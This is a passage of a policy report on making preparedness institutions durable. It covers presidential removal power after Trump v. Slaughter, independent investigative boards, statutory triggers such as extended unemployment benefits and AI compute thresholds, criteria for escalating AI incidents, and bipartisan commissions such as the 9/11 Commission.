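In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) then tested whether insulation from the president affected how long agencies lasted. The 423 agencies in the sample had a median life of ten years. Lewis used a survival model, which estimates how much each feature multiplies an agency's expected lifetime and allows for agencies that still existed when the data ended. A feature with coefficient *b* multiplies the typical lifetime by e to the power *b*, and the last column below shows this multiplier for each of Lewis's coefficients.

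| Feature | Share of agencies | Coefficient | Typical lifetime multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created by statute, not by executive action | 42% | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 14% | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| Party limits on appointments | 5% | 1.16 | 3.2 |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | 9% | 1.41 | 4.1 |

Agencies with fixed terms had about a 35% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 25% for those without. But being run by a board or commission halved an agency's typical lifetime. By the same arithmetic, a commission with fixed terms but no party limit would be expected to last about three-quarters as long as an otherwise similar agency under a single head. If it also had a party limit, it would be expected to last about two and a half times as long as the single-head agency.

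The result for fixed terms is the least certain. It passed only a lenient statistical test, and it failed even that in two of the four alternative versions of the model that included fixed terms. Lewis also cites research on the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which handles disputes between employers and unions. That research found that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the board through ordinary appointments.

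Lewis's explanation is that insulated agencies stay close to the views of the middle member of Congress, which change slowly, so Congress has less reason to close the agencies. He assumed that insulation keeps agencies close to those views, because no measure of policy existed across so many agencies. The evidence that political change endangers agencies is more direct. An agency's yearly risk of termination rose by 65% when the White House was held by a different party than when the agency was created.

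Lewis did not test for-cause removal protection separately, so the study cannot show how much less durable agencies became in June 2026. It also measures only whether an agency survives, so one with empty seats and no budget for inspections would still count as a success.

### What the Court decided

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued, and the lower courts sided with her because of Humphrey's Executor, a unanimous 1935 Supreme Court decision about the same agency. In that case, President Roosevelt had dismissed a commissioner whose views he disliked. The Court held that Congress could forbid such dismissals because the FTC did "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial"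 work and exercised no part of the executive power.

The U.S. Supreme Court overruled that decision 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, the president, and that officials who use it act for him. He concluded that the president cannot answer for their work unless he can dismiss them. Roberts relied heavily on the First Congress, which created the first departments in 1789 and, in his reading, accepted that the president could dismiss the department heads without anyone's permission.

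The Court named three things the FTC does that clearly count as using executive power: making binding rules, deciding cases against companies in its own proceedings, and suing in federal court on behalf of the United States. It did not define executive power completely. More generally, an agency uses that power when it carries out a law against private parties. Most regulators do all of this, so a decision about one commission threatens many others.

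Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent that the Constitution never mentions the president removing executive officials. She argued that the founders and early judges held more varied views than Roberts admitted, and that Congress had relied on independent commissions for well over a century. She also thought the majority had left too much unsettled and, in a passage quoted by the ABA Journal, predicted that "chaos will follow". The open questions include whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials, such as the judges who hear cases inside agencies, and how far the ruling reaches into the ordinary civil service.

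### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, in Trump v. Cook, the Court voted 5 to 4 to keep Lisa Cook in office as a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, while her case continues. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over alleged false statements in mortgage documents, which she denied making. As the law firm Paul, Weiss explains, the majority held that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond by a set deadline. It also found her removal protection constitutional, because the Federal Reserve continues the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress designed to operate independently of the president.

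DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) stresses that this was an interim ruling. Trump may attempt the dismissal again with a proper procedure, and the courts have yet to decide whether the allegations would justify it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in Slaughter, objected that the Court did not need to settle the constitutional question yet.

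The exception would be hard to extend to health or AI. It rests on the history of two early banks, and an independent preparedness agency would need a comparable precedent. The federal government's first health service, which Congress founded in 1798 to treat sick sailors, was part of the Treasury rather than independent. Sotomayor asked why monetary policy alone should be exempt from the rule, and the majority's answer relied on history, which is of little use to anyone designing a new agency.

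### What Congress can still use

Congress still decides which agencies exist and what they may do. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reviews Congress's remaining tools and warns that some could slow agencies down or leave them unable to act.

A quorum rule requires a minimum number of members before an agency can make decisions. The Senate can keep a board below that number by refusing to confirm a president's nominees, which prevents him from using the board. But a president can also break a quorum by dismissing members. When Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the NLRB in January 2025, the board lost its quorum for most of the year and could not rule on cases brought by workers and employers.

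Supermajority voting makes the minority party's members harder to ignore. If a five-member board can have no more than three members from one party and needs four votes to act, the president's party needs at least one vote from the other side, so the president has a reason to keep those seats filled. The drawback is that the board can deadlock, as the Federal Election Commission often does. The commission has six seats, no more than three for each party, and needs four votes for most important decisions. When its members split evenly along party lines, suspected violations of campaign finance law are left without a decision. In 2025, a dismissal and resignations left it with too few members to act at all.

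The Senate can demand qualified people because it confirms nominees, and Congress could extend the confirmation requirement to more junior posts. A fixed term has some value even if the president can dismiss the official, because an official who wants another term must be confirmed again. The usual drawback of requiring confirmation is delay. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had no quorum from January 2017 until March 2022, and thousands of cases piled up.

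Congress can also require an agency to publish evidence, consult the public or hold hearings before it acts. Courts can enforce these duties when a president wants a sudden change of policy, but the duties burden useful changes just as much. In 1975 Congress added hearings and cross-examination to the procedure for the FTC's consumer protection rules, and in later decades the commission made few new rules under that procedure.

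Finally, Congress can take back an agency's powers, divide them among other agencies or abolish the agency. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, asked whether Congress would have given these agencies so much authority if it had known the president would control them. He also thought a president would probably veto any bill to reduce that authority. A weakened agency would also be less useful to any president, whether well-meaning or hostile.

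Most of these tools make it harder for an agency to act. That helps if a president tries to turn a regulator against his opponents. But preparedness usually decays through inaction, when nobody replaces expired supplies or investigates a near miss, and a quorum rule cannot make anyone do either. A legal deadline for carrying out an inspection addresses that problem better, although agencies often miss such deadlines, as they did with the Dodd-Frank financial rules.

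### Bodies that only investigate

The U.S. Supreme Court may have left room for independent agencies that find facts and make recommendations. The Slaughter opinion contrasts the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which an agency may use to help Congress legislate. It adds that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own functions. But these passages do not decide whether the president can dismiss the members of any particular investigative board. Justice Clarence Thomas did not join the part of the opinion that contains the contrast, so that part has five votes.

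The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) would be a good test. It investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents, and it can recommend changes but not order them. Its five members serve five-year terms and have for-cause removal protection. The board also has a quorum rule and a limit on how many members can belong to the same party. Congress separated it from the Transportation Department in 1974 because the department's own decisions may have contributed to an accident. The collision near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, involved an army helicopter and federal air traffic control.

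Besides investigating, the board requires airlines to report accidents, issues subpoenas that courts can enforce, and hears appeals from pilots who have lost their licences. Deciding such appeals looks like the in-house adjudication that the Court treats as executive. Congress could move the appeals to another body to strengthen the NTSB's claim to protection, but a court might still object to the subpoenas.

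In May 2025 Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, a Democratic member of the NTSB, and Brown sued. Neither Slaughter nor Cook settled whether the president may dismiss NTSB members without cause.

Congress modelled the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates explosions and leaks at industrial plants, on the NTSB. Its members have the same kind of removal protection as the NTSB's, and DLA Piper reports that the dissenters listed it among the agencies whose leaders the president could now remove at will. The board cannot fine companies. Since 2020, however, a board rule has required them to report serious accidental releases within eight hours, and the Court called making binding rules an executive power.

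Vacancies and proposals to end its funding have threatened the chemical board more than removal has, and removal protection would not have solved either problem. Congress authorized the board in 1990, but it did not begin work until 1998. Starting in 2020, it had only one member for about a year and a half. The Trump administration proposed closing it in the 2026 budget, as it had done repeatedly in the president's first term, when Congress kept funding it.

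Congress could protect investigators from the president's removal power by placing them in the legislative branch, beside its auditor, the GAO. Such a body could report to Congress but could not enforce the law. It would also depend on Congress's continued interest. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, closed in 1995 after a new majority stopped its funding. Anyone who proposes a board to investigate AI incidents faces a choice between these limits and exposure to the president's removal power.

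### The case for presidential control

Roberts defends the president's removal power on grounds of accountability as well as history. He argues that if power is spread among officials whom nobody can dismiss, voters cannot tell whom to blame when things go wrong. He also argues that these agencies were never free of politics, since an agency that no longer depends on the president depends more on Congress. To support this, he quotes a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the three dissenters.

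Lewis describes the same shift towards Congress and sees a drawback in it too. In the late 1930s Senator Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate the nation's waterways, saying that transport "should be no political football". As president, Truman found transport policy scattered across agencies he could not direct, and came to support a single department. The case for presidential control is stronger in an emergency. During an epidemic somebody has to decide quickly which hospitals get scarce supplies, and a board that needs four votes is poorly suited to doing that.

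The dissenters reply that Congress, itself elected, designed these commissions so that some decisions would rest on technical knowledge rather than party loyalty. Elections also work badly as a check on preparedness, because voters rarely notice neglect until a disaster, and by then a successor may be in office. Presidential control therefore suits emergency response better than investigations of the government's own failures, where the president may have an interest in the findings.

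### South Korea's disease control agency

South Korea strengthened its disease control agency without protecting the agency's director from dismissal. The government had founded the agency in 2004, after the SARS epidemic, as part of the health ministry. In 2015 MERS, another coronavirus disease, infected 186 people in the country and killed 38. The government then raised the director to vice-minister rank, but the ministry still controlled the agency's budget and senior appointments.

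In September 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the centre became the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency, with its own budget and control over its staffing. An early plan would have moved the centre's research institute to the ministry, leaving the new agency with a higher rank but fewer people and less money. After public criticism, President Moon Jae-in ordered officials to reconsider the plan. The agency kept the institute and gained nearly 400 new posts, an increase of about two-fifths.

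Moon's successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, replaced the agency's first head, Jeong Eun-kyeong, within days of taking office in May 2022. The agency kept its separate status both then and when the presidency changed parties in 2025. Korea's experience suggests that a separate budget and permanent posts can outlast the person in charge. The agency has not yet faced another pandemic, though, and the legislature could still reverse the 2020 law by an ordinary vote.

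## Automatic triggers from unemployment benefits to AI compute thresholds

An agency with its own budget can still hesitate in an emergency, and Congress may be too divided to direct it. A statutory trigger starts or stops a measure when an indicator crosses a level set in law, so nobody has to make a new decision. The United States has used one since 1970 to extend unemployment benefits when jobs are scarce. During COVID-19, similar rules released money to poor countries and imposed curfews in Germany. Several AI laws now use the amount of computation used to train a model to determine which companies have extra safety duties. Triggers can save time and bargaining, but lawmakers have to choose the thresholds before they know what the next emergency will look like.

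### The parts of a trigger

A trigger needs an indicator, such as a state's unemployment rate, and a level at which the law requires an action, such as paying benefits for longer. Some triggers also have a look-back, which compares the latest figure with earlier ones to distinguish a sudden change from a lasting condition. The law also has to specify when the action ends and whose figures count.

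A trigger can fail because of a mistake in one part, even if the other parts are sound. The US unemployment benefits trigger has a reasonable indicator and level, but its look-back stopped payments in states where unemployment was still very high.

### Extended unemployment benefits

American states traditionally pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. The Extended Benefits programme adds 13 or 20 weeks when a state's unemployment is high, and the federal government and the state normally each pay half of the cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*.

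The programme's standard indicator is the insured unemployment rate, the share of insured workers who are drawing regular benefits. The extra weeks start when this rate averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 120% of its average for the same weeks of the previous two years. Since 1992 states have been able to add a test based on the total unemployment rate, which comes from household surveys and includes people who are not claiming benefits. If *U* is the average rate over three months, adjusted for the season, a state qualifies under this test when:

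*U* now ≥ 6.5%, and *U* now ≥ 1.10 × the lower of *U* one year ago and *U* two years ago

When the total unemployment rate is 8% or more, a state can pay 20 extra weeks of benefits instead of 13. The benefits stop when the state no longer meets any of the tests it has adopted. The US Department of Labor's *Extended Benefit Triggers* found that triggers using the total rate reached substantially more of the people who had run out of regular benefits, and that the comparisons with earlier years made a major difference.

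The look-back stops states with permanently high unemployment from paying the extra weeks every year, because Congress designed the programme for recessions. But in a long slump, unemployment is also high in the earlier years, so a state can fail the test once its unemployment stops rising.

By late 2010 this was about to happen across the country. Congress temporarily let states compare their current unemployment rate with the rate three years earlier as well. Figures from the US Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2011* (2011) show that in October 2011, whether a state's legislature had adopted the change mattered more than the state's unemployment rate.

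| | Arizona | Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| As a share of the rate one year earlier | 94% | 108% |
| Two years earlier | 93% | 98% |
| Three years earlier | 155% | 202% |
| Look-back in use | Two years | Three years |
| Result | Benefits ended on 11 June 2011 | 20 extra weeks |

Dividing Arizona's 9.3% by these percentages gives earlier rates of about 9.9%, 10.0% and 6.0%. With a two-year look-back, the state needed a rate of about 10.9% (1.10 × 9.9%) to pass the comparison. With a three-year look-back, 6.6% would have been enough, and Arizona's actual rate would have qualified it for 20 weeks. Arizona's governor had called a special session in June to adopt the longer look-back, but the legislature adjourned without doing so. The federal government was temporarily paying almost all of the programme's cost.

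Other legislatures bargained over the change. NELP (2015), a group that campaigns for workers' rights, complains that legislators under pressure from business used it to push other measures. Michigan's law adopting the longer look-back also cut regular state benefits from 26 weeks to 20.

The extra year only postponed the problem. CBPP's *230,000 Long-Term Unemployed Lost Jobless Benefits This Week* (2012) reported that payments had ended in eight states on one Sunday in May 2012 and in 25 states since January. California was among the eight, even though its unemployment rate was about 11%. The San Francisco Bay Guardian reported that California's rate was 8% above the comparison level, just short of the 10% required for payments to continue.

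The cutoff immediately ended payments to about 93,000 Californians. California EDD (2012), the state agency that pays the benefits, attributed it to an economy that had improved over the previous three years. CBPP, a think tank, argued that benefits had ended because conditions had not become much worse. The figures support CBPP, since the unemployment rate was 8% higher than three years earlier.

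The indicator caused a different failure in 2020. The insured rate leaves out people who have moved from regular benefits to an extension, so it falls when people run out of regular benefits, even if they are still out of work. *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* describes this in Minnesota. The share of people reporting unemployment to the state's system held fairly steady, while the share on regular benefits fell quickly. In December 2020 federal officials announced that Minnesota's extended benefits would end.

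### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank launched its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016, because donors had been slow to provide money during the West African Ebola epidemic. Part of it worked as insurance for the world's poorest countries. Donors paid premiums, and investors and insurance companies agreed to lose up to $425 million if an outbreak met certain conditions. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives these conditions for a coronavirus:

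- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There had been at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries that belonged to the bank's lending arms.
- Confirmed cases made up more than 20% of the total.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- An independent firm, AIR Worldwide, found that cases in the member countries were growing exponentially.

The last condition delayed the payment. COVID-19 first met the growth test on 31 March 2020, but AIR also needed data for the following week, and its report is dated 16 April. On 27 April the facility allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries, and it had transferred all of it by 30 September. This was the most the contracts allowed for a coronavirus, made up of all $150 million in one class of bonds and swaps (contracts with insurers) and 16.67% of the $275 million in the other.

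The World Bank presents the payout as early, noting that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases, or 4,653, when all the conditions were met. Those figures imply a world total of about 750,000, which matches the count at the end of March. The total had passed two million by the date of AIR's report. Countries that could test few people reported few cases, so the 0.62% may reflect limited testing as much as limited spread of the virus.

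A human decision was much faster. The US health secretary opened CDC's outbreak reserve on 22 January, twelve weeks before AIR's report. The World Bank facility also had a smaller cash fund, whose steering body could send money within days of approving it. That fund paid $61.4 million for Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019. The facility's insurance paid nothing for the second outbreak, which killed more than 2,000 people, because the outbreak never caused 20 deaths in another country.

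Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, points out that the facility eventually paid out more than the public money put into it. The insurance also paid out more than the $107.2 million donors spent on premiums. But one payout in three years is too little to judge whether the price was fair, and a better return did not help countries that needed the money in February. The World Bank let the insurance end on 15 July 2020. Countries could use the money only to respond to an outbreak that had already reached them, so it did not pay for laboratories or training beforehand.

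### Germany's emergency brake

In early 2021 the German federal government and the 16 states agreed on an "emergency brake", a set of restrictions for places where infections rose too far. The states did not apply it consistently. The federal parliament therefore passed a law on 22 April that took effect directly, without state regulations (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2021).

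The indicator was the number of new infections per 100,000 residents over seven days, published by the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency. If a district exceeded 100 on three consecutive days, restrictions began two days later. They ended two days after the figure had stayed below 100 for five consecutive working days. A household could meet only one other person and that person's young children. Residents had to stay at home between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., with exceptions for work, emergencies and, until midnight, solitary exercise. Other rules covered shops, restaurants, masks and working from home. Schools had to close if the infection figure exceeded 165, according to the broadcaster DW.

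The law expired on 30 June 2021. Infections had fallen sharply by then, but vaccination and warmer weather contributed, so we cannot tell from the fall alone how much the brake helped.

In November Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected complaints against the curfews and contact limits. Its *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions* (2021) accepts that the measures seriously interfered with basic rights but finds them proportionate in an extremely dangerous situation. Parliament had acted within its discretion in choosing the infection rate as the indicator and setting the level at 100. The court gave weight to the law's short duration and to the restrictions applying only where and while infections were high. The expiry date thus helped a severe measure survive in court, although expiry dates have weakened the US preparedness act.

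The indicator soon became less useful. Vaccinated people were less likely to need hospital care, so the same number of infections put less pressure on hospitals. In September 2021 parliament made hospital admissions the main measure for later restrictions.

### How compute thresholds work

A compute threshold is the number of operations in an AI model's training above which legal duties apply. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. For most language models, a good estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data.

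The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, both use a threshold of 10^26.

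Computation is an indirect sign of danger, but a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. The EU can therefore require developers to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. A test of the finished model would give less warning. The threshold also spares small companies, because training runs of this size cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

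Fixed compute thresholds become outdated as developers find ways to get the same performance from less computation. If a capability needs *C* operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, it will need *C* / *g*^*t* operations after *t* years. With a threefold improvement each year, a capability that needed 10^26 operations needs 10^26 / 3^2, or about 1.1 × 10^25, two years later. About five weeks after that, it falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 as well.

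Threefold a year is close to the usual estimate. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. A threshold would last much longer if the true figure were fourteen months than if it were five.

| Halving time | Improvement per year | What a 10^26 capability needs after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
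|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.2 years |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 years |

Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4 gives a rough check. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its main training run therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU's threshold. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, took about 2.1 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V3 performed better on standard tests with less than a sixth of the computation, which implies that the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of at least 2.9 a year.

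These estimates are uncertain. Epoch's figures measured how well models predict text and used data only up to 2023. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that most of the past gains depended on training at large scale, and that small models had improved much more slowly. But companies can now improve a model without necessarily adding much to its training compute, by letting it compute for longer when it answers or by training it on the output of a larger model.

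### Who may change the number

Under the EU act, the European Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with technical progress. It can do this by a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no such risk. Biden's order let the commerce secretary revise its threshold, but that power ended with the order.

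In California, only the legislature can change the definition, although a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027. New York also wrote its threshold into the statute. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have allowed an agency to revise the threshold, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He argued that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

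Even when a compute threshold is easy to revise, regulators still have to decide whether to raise or lower it. If legislators fear a particular capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If they want the law to cover only the most advanced developers, it has to rise, because companies spend more on computation each year and ordinary models eventually cross any fixed threshold. A regulator who doesn't know which goal the legislature had could defend a change in either direction.

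### Criteria for escalating an AI incident

Compute thresholds apply before anyone knows whether a model will cause harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a trigger for use after an incident, when governments must decide whether it needs an international response. The proposal sorts incidents into three groups: "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer help, and "discard" if no international response is necessary.

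An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI contribute to the incident?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, for instance for military use?
3. Did a model assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal its weights (the trained parameters), or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these means immediate escalation.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with others, so that they should count as one?
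5. How severe is the harm? Levels 4 and 5 of a five-level scale count as severe or catastrophic.
6. Does containing it require more than one country?
7. Will irreversible damage in one country affect others?
8. If disaster was narrowly avoided, did the near miss reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere?

The third criterion is the most useful idea borrowed from public health. Under the World Health Organization's rules, governments must report even one case of smallpox or a new human influenza, without waiting for deaths. Gomez and colleagues argue that the same approach is justified for AI when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. For example, a developer may notice that someone has stolen a model but not see what the thief does with it. The EU act and California's law mostly require reports only after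 harm is confirmed.

The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The escalated incidents included a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. One discarded case was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, so the incident failed the first criterion and was never assessed against the third. Placing the causation test first prevents false alarms, but in a real weapons case it could delay a warning until investigators had finished.

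Harm that adds up across many people was the hardest to classify. At the peak of one incident, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualized images an hour without the consent of the people depicted. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Neither case reached level 4 in any single category, but the researchers rated both "escalate" after counting many small harms together. The scale has no rule for combining categories, so another assessor could have reached a different result.

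A problem that never stops would also keep an ordinary trigger on permanently. Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring the problem's normal rate and acting when the rate rises sharply or passes an agreed limit, as banks do with fraud. Comparing harm with its normal rate resembles the look-back in unemployment benefits and could have the same flaw, because a high but steady level of harm would become the baseline.

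The criteria were tested on only ten cases, and the team that designed them also judged the results. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, stress that any such rule depends on shared definitions and on whether whoever applies it has the necessary data. Usually only the developer can see an incident early, and the developer has the least reason to report it.

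### Speed, manipulation and false alarms

| Trigger | Speed | How the indicator can mislead | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended benefits | Uses averages over about three months | People who give up looking for work, or move to an extension, drop out of a rate | Stops too early in a long slump |
| Pandemic bonds | More than 15 weeks after the first reports | Countries with few tests report few cases | Pays late or not at all |
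| Emergency brake | Days | More testing finds more infections | Restricts areas whose hospitals have room |
| Compute threshold | Before training ends | Companies do the calculation and can improve a model by other means | Misses efficient models and catches harmless large ones |
| AI escalation criteria (proposed) | Immediate for listed events, if someone reports them | Developers hold most of the evidence | Discards cases in which AI's role is unproven |

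Each extra condition makes a false alarm less likely but slows the response. The pandemic bonds paid out only if every condition held at once, which protected investors from paying for small outbreaks. Germany accepted a higher risk of unnecessary restrictions so that it could act faster, and limited the damage by switching them off quickly. A trigger's sensitivity should depend on what it does. A single event can reasonably trigger a warning between governments, because a needless warning takes up only a few hours of officials' time, but an order to stop training a model would need stronger evidence.

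A trigger is easiest to manipulate when the organization that supplies the number also stands to lose from the resulting action, so figures from a statistics office or an outside auditor are preferable to a company's own calculation. Independent figures can still measure the wrong thing, as the insured unemployment rate did.

### How legislatures override triggers

Legislators override a trigger most readily when it imposes a visible loss. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that cut Medicare's fees to doctors if spending grew too fast. After a cut took effect in 2002, doctors objected, and Congress passed 17 laws between 2003 and 2014 to prevent further cuts. It repealed the formula in 2015.

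Unemployed people had less success. When benefits began to end in early 2012, recipients needed Congress to lengthen the look-back period again. Congress did not, so the benefits ended by default, as they would under a sunset clause.

Officials can also adjust a trigger without a vote. *Unemployment Insurance in 2011* (Lancaster 2012) reports that in June 2011 the Labor Department began rounding the 110% comparison to two decimal places instead of four. A state with a ratio of 1.096 had previously failed the test, but under the new method its ratio rounded to 1.10 and it passed.

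Congress has kept the Extended Benefits trigger for more than fifty years, but in most recessions it has also passed a temporary extension. These extensions have usually been more generous than the permanent programme, and each has required a political agreement. When Congress fails to agree, the trigger gives some unemployed people additional weeks of benefits, provided that the unemployment rate in their state is still rising.

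## Bipartisan commissions and the cost of partisan ownership

When one party passes a law alone, the other party has a reason to attack it after the next election. Sponsors of post-disaster reforms have therefore turned to bipartisan commissions, hoping that both parties will treat the resulting law as their own. Most of these sponsors have the 9/11 Commission in mind. Congress considered a similar commission for COVID-19 but never created it. In late 2026, several Democrats and former officials were asking for a commission or a special committee on AI. A commission can help a divided Congress pass a reform soon after a disaster, but there is much less evidence that it makes the reform last.

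### What a new majority does to old programmes

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell estimated how often federal programmes end and also studied when they end. They followed every federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003, a total of 2,059 according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. They tracked changes in funding and distinguished programmes that had ended from those that Congress had restructured. Congress was more likely to end, restructure or cut a programme when the party make-up of the sitting Congress differed substantially from that of the Congress that had created it.

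Terminations rose sharply in the first year of the Reagan administration. Republicans had just taken the Senate for the first time since the 1950s, and the 1981 budget law merged 77 grant programmes into nine block grants, including one for preventive health.

At the yearly rates Patashnik cited in his Niskanen Center interview, between a third and two-fifths of new programmes would end or change substantially within ten years. Lewis found that agencies are more likely to close when the other party holds the White House.

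These studies compare which party was in power at different times, and neither measures how many members of each party voted for a programme when it passed. They show that a change of the party in power endangers programmes, but they don't show that votes from both parties would have reduced that danger.

The Affordable Care Act passed in 2010 with no Republican votes. Scheffler (2024) examined the parts of the act that Congress or the courts later repealed or scaled back, some of which had never taken effect. He attributes these losses partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", meaning that some choices that helped the bill pass also made the law easier to undo.

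However, successful repeals of the act's provisions often had votes from both parties. Its tax on expensive employer health plans was unpopular with both unions and businesses, and in 2019 the House voted 419 to 6 to repeal it before anyone had paid it. Two years earlier, Republicans had tried to repeal the act's core on their own and failed. Congress also soon repealed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, although large majorities of both parties had passed it. Passing a law on party lines makes it a target, but bipartisan votes do little to protect a measure that has angry opponents and few defenders.

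### How a commission is meant to help

In the usual design, leaders of the two parties appoint equal numbers of well-known people who no longer hold office and so have less to lose by agreeing with each other. The law gives the commission a deadline and often the power to issue subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents or testify. Members try to reach a unanimous report, because a split one would let each party quote only its own members. Afterwards they lobby for their recommendations, ideally in pairs, one from each party.

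In *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), the political scientist Jordan Tama studied more than fifty US national security commissions since the early 1980s. He found that they were most likely to produce reform when they followed a crisis, and that a narrow mandate also helped. In his account, a crisis puts politicians under pressure to act while they still disagree about what to do. A proposal backed by respected figures from both parties lets them act without appearing to give in to their opponents.

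Without a crisis, Congress may not act on a commission's recommendations. In early 2001, the Hart-Rudman commission warned of a major attack on American soil and recommended a new agency for homeland security, but Congress did not create the department until November 2002, after the September 11 attacks.

Tama's evidence comes from national security, where the parties have often agreed more than on health or business regulation. Crises also produce laws, such as the Patriot Act, without any commission, so a commission that reports after a disaster may get credit for a reform that would have passed anyway. The 9/11 Commission is a better test than most because it reported nearly three years after the attacks, when Congress had already passed its first round of laws.

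### The 9/11 Commission

President George W. Bush initially resisted an independent inquiry into the September 11 attacks. Relatives of the victims campaigned for one, and Congress created the commission in November 2002, more than 14 months after the attacks. Each party appointed five members, none of whom could hold government office. Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor, chaired it, with Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman, as vice-chair. A subpoena required the agreement of both men or the votes of six members, so neither party could issue one alone. The commission subpoenaed the Federal Aviation Administration and the Defense Department when they were slow to hand over records.

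The 9/11 Commission's mandate covered the facts and causes of the attacks and what the government should do to prevent others. Congress extended the original May 2004 deadline by two months. All ten members signed the report, which came out that July, during a presidential campaign, and made 41 recommendations. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, endorsed them almost at once, which made it hard for President Bush to ignore them.

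Some of the 9/11 Commission's ideas came from a private task force on national security that the Markle Foundation, a charity that works on information technology, convened in April 2002. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) credits the task force with a blueprint, finished within six months, for moving intelligence agencies from a "need to know" to a "need to share" approach while protecting civil liberties. Agencies had begun to carry out the blueprint before the commission took up the task force's findings. Zoë Baird ran the foundation at the time and so has an interest in this account, but the two bodies were closely linked, since Philip Zelikow, the task force's executive director, went on to direct the commission's staff.

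In December 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act by 336 votes to 75 in the House and 89 to 2 in the Senate. It created a director of national intelligence to oversee the separate intelligence agencies, set up the National Counterterrorism Center, and required agencies to share information about terrorism. House Republicans close to the Pentagon held up the bill until it protected the defence secretary's authority, and the new director got less control over budgets and staff than the commission had proposed.

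Congress was least willing to reform itself. The commission found that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 committees and subcommittees, and asked each chamber to give one committee the main responsibility for overseeing the department. It also wanted either a joint committee on intelligence or a single committee in each chamber with power over both policy and spending. Both chambers created or renamed a homeland security committee, but other committees kept much of their control over the department, and a few years later more than 100 committees and subcommittees oversaw it. The Senate also rejected a proposal to let its intelligence committee control intelligence spending. These changes required little money and no new agency, but they would have taken power from the members who had to vote for them.

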